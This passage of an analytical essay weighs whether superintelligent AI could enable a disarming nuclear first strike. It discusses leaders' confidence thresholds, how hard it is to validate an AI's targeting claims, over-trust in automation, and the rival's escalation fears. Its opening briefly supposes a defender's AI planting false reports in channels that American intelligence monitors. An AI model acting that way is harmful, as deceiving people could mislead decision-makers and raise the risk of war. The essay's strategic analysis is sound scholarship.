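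If the locations are also unknown, the defender's AI can make the attacker's information worse. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest it could plant false reports in channels that American intelligence monitors. Lalwani also cites Geist's argument that AI will improve deception.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani address most of this case. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats China's own AI as the main reason China would probably be safe. Pimpale assumes one country is far ahead, so his argument doesn't apply to evenly matched rivals. He says a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to get. Delaney likewise thinks the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first.

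### Why a leader's confidence matters

A strike that would succeed still won't happen if the leader who has to order it doesn't believe in it. Suppose success is worth G to the leader and failure would cost L. Striking makes sense only if the leader's own estimate of the chance of success is greater than

L ÷ (G + L)

If failure is 99 times as bad as success is good, the leader's estimate of the chance of success has to exceed 99 percent to justify an attack. Suppose an AI reports a 99.5 percent chance, but the leader thinks there is one chance in ten that its data are wrong and the strike would fail. The leader's estimate is only about 90 percent, so the leader doesn't attack, even if the AI is right.

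Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Such a claim would be hard to prove. To be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, its operators need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, and nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. Winter-Levy adds that a simulated attack on a rival's command network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network, whose details are secret.

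Too much confidence would be worse, because a leader who trusted AI too much might order a strike with a poor chance of success. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it correctly only after long experience. He cites 2003, when false confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of aircraft led to attacks on friendly forces. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to trust it too much.

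Leaders also differ in how much damage they would accept. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so a strike could be worth preparing even if some missiles got through. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds, in a reply to a reader, that a government that cares less about its civilians would be willing to attack with a smaller lead.

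The rival's beliefs matter too. Delaney doubts that superintelligence could disable a whole arsenal, but he sees about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Pimpale warns that frightened governments may build more weapons and prepare to launch on warning before anyone finishes the satellites or interceptors. They might also move their launchers out of garrison, which would make accidental war more likely but remove the conditions in which judgment alone is most likely to succeed.
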